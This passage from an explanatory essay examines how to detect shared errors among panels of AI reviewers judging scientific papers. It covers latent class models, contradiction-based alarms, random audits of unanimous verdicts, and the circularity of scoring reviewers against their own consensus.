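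This ambiguity probably contributed to the results of *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024). The paper simulated four medical tests, two of which were dependent, under 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size and other settings. Standard checks identified the dependent pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model that assumed independence also overestimated the share of cases the dependent tests detected, by a median of 9.4 percentage points.

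If four reviewers A, B, C and D are independent, the covariance of A and B times that of C and D equals the covariance of A and D times that of B and C. Jaffe and colleagues use this rule to find pairs that share errors in larger panels. For each pair, they add up the departures from the rule over every choice of two other reviewers. A pair that shares errors departs from the rule with most choices, while an unrelated pair does so much less often.

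They tried this on programs that identify cancer mutations. On a dataset with 124 programs, pairs with high scores, calculated from the votes alone, were reliably found to be dependent when checked against the correct answers. Accounting for the dependence also improved the combined verdict on all three datasets. On one, the average of the error rates on true and false mutations fell from 2.3% to 1.8%.

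The method assumes that the panel consists of several groups, each with its own source of information, and that the sources err independently. If the whole panel shares one source, the votes look the same as they would if the reviewers were independent and whatever the source implies were true. The method can therefore detect a group within the panel that shares a source, but not a misconception shared by the whole panel.

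*CARE* instead tries to separate an item's quality from other influences on the reviewers' scores, such as length or style. It looks for a few hidden factors that explain why the scores vary together, and treats the strongest as quality. On human reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, one of the remaining factors correlated at 0.49 with text length. The average error in the combined score was 1.96 with CARE, compared with 2.27 with simple averaging.

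If reviewers respond more strongly to fluent writing than to sound reasoning, though, the strongest shared factor will be fluency, and the method will treat it as quality. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated items when it is doubtful that the strongest shared factor is quality. An organiser may also need human ratings to choose between the method's two versions. On one test of preferences between answers, one version was right 69.5% of the time, while the other was right 54.3% of the time and did worse than a majority vote.

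Knowing the likely source of dependence beforehand helps considerably. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which models that included the correct dependent pairs were much less biased than models that assumed independence. When the researchers had to estimate a complex pattern of dependence from the data, the calculations often failed to converge. An organiser who knows that two reviewers come from the same base model should therefore specify that pair as dependent before fitting the statistical model.

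Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that wrongly assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of cases wrong however many reviewers are added, even if every reviewer does better than chance. This happens because the method treats agreement among reviewers who make the same mistake as overwhelming evidence.

### What contradictions can prove

Disagreement between reviewers can prove that some verdicts are wrong, without an answer key or any assumption about independence. If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on 30% of papers, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those papers. Their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one reviewer is wrong on 15% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more than two possible verdicts. The method checks every possible tally of how many items each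 verdict is correct for, and raises an alarm if no tally would let all the reviewers meet a required accuracy. It can't raise an alarm about reviewers who always agree.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two reviewers who agree share errors. They ask each reviewer about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A reviewer that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two reviewers that each accept both have made the same error. The organiser can count these shared errors without knowing which claim is false.

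Suppose two reviewers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those 10 they both accept the true claim as well. These six contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one reviewer rejected the true claim, so the test doesn't count them. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could prove without labels that at least 11% were false.

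An organiser could ask the reviewers in separate sessions whether a trial had enough patients and whether it had too few. Consistent answers wouldn't show that the reviewers are independent, because they may all hold the same false belief.

| Method | What it must assume | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rates; Dawid and Skene | Errors are independent, and reviewers do better than chance | Any shared error, which it may count as accuracy |
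| Testing the fit with four or more reviewers | The rest of the model is correct | Which reviewers are dependent, and why |
| Jaffe and colleagues | The panel has several groups with independent sources | An error that the whole panel shares |
| *CARE* | Quality is the strongest shared influence, or some human ratings exist | A shared preference that is stronger than quality |
| Contradictory claims | Exactly one claim in each pair is true | Shared errors that are consistent |

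### Audit the unanimous verdicts

A more direct approach is to have experts check a random sample of verdicts. Sending them only the items on which reviewers disagree would save money but miss every unanimous error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong.

If a share r of unanimous verdicts is wrong, the probability that n random checks find no errors is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

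r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 30 checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. After 100, it could be as high as about 3%. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors, which is more than a working year if an expert needs a full day per paper.

A smaller audit can still reveal serious dependence. Three independent reviewers who are each 80% accurate are wrong in about 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts, compared with 10% for the panel that repeats a common verdict on 30% of papers. An audit of 100 unanimous verdicts should therefore find one or two errors if the reviewers are independent and about ten if they are like that panel. The audit should sample "sound" and "flawed" verdicts separately, because missed flaws and false alarms may have different causes.

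The organiser should choose papers for experts to check at random, with known probabilities. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 700 papers and split on 300. Experts check 100 of the unanimous verdicts and find two errors, then check 50 of the majority verdicts on split papers and find 15. The estimated total is 0.02 × 700 + 0.3 × 300, or 104 errors. Pooling the 17 errors in 150 checks would give a higher estimate, 113, because the audit checked a larger share of the split papers.

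Experts should judge each paper before they see the panel's verdict, but they will still miss some errors. If they recognise only 60% of the panel's mistakes, 100 checks that find no mistakes can't rule out an error rate of about 5%, compared with 3% if they recognised every mistake. An audit may also go out of date when the material changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a reviewer's error rates can depend on whose work it is judging, so an organiser can't assume that rates measured on one AI agent's work apply to another's.

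If experts can't check enough papers, another option is to give reviewers trusted reference material. *JuryProbe* (2026) found that AI reviewers without references tended to miss the same false claims, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.37 in its two main tests. It proposes checking a panel's verdicts against references when the panel's agreement looks risky.

### Other sources of correct answers

Later events show whether some verdicts were right. Another laboratory may fail to replicate an experiment, or a forecast in the paper may come true. The organiser can compare these outcomes with the dated verdicts saved when the panel ran. The comparison takes little work, but the outcomes can take years to arrive, and the sample is biased because scientists mostly try to replicate prominent or surprising work. A paper may be unsound even if no correction has been published.

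For mathematics and software, a proof checker or a program's actual output can settle some questions much sooner. Most of the effort goes into translating the proof into a formal language or assembling the code and data. These checks cover only part of a review. A formal proof may establish a slightly different theorem from the one in the paper, and a program may run correctly on unsuitable data.

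An outside human panel can judge the remaining parts, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. People share errors too, but probably fewer than current models do. Kohli estimated that ten people labelling the same sentence pairs and stories provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and a panel of specialists with the same training could be less independent.

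How well an AI judge appears to agree with people can also depend on which people are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, although each panel's combined ratings were reliable. A report should therefore state who the raters were. It should also publish each rater's scores, because *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that combining the labels of people who disagree often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass humans.

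### Don't let the panel write the answer key

The easiest substitute for expert labels is the models' consensus, but using it as the answer key can make any panel look independent. Suppose an organiser scores three reviewers against their majority verdict. If all three agree, none is marked wrong, and if they split, only the one in the minority is. Two reviewers can never be marked wrong on the same item, so φ can't be above zero.

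If three independent reviewers are each 80% accurate, scoring them against this key would give each an accuracy of 84% and every pair a φ of −0.19. The reviewers who repeat a common verdict on 30% of papers would get 89% and −0.13. The dependent panel would seem more accurate than the independent one, and both would seem to share fewer errors than chance predicts.

Using different models to write the answer key reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if those models make the same mistakes as the reviewers. Kohli avoided a newer version of the RewardBench test because some of its answers came from models in the same families as those on the panel, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions.

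Grading can also introduce circularity. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, the model that inserted an error also decided whether a reviewer had found it. This is less serious than letting a model decide what is true, because the location of the error was already known. A model might still grade reviewers more leniently if they describe errors as it does. The benchmark also compared the passages reviewers chose with the altered text word by word, which doesn't depend on any model's judgment.
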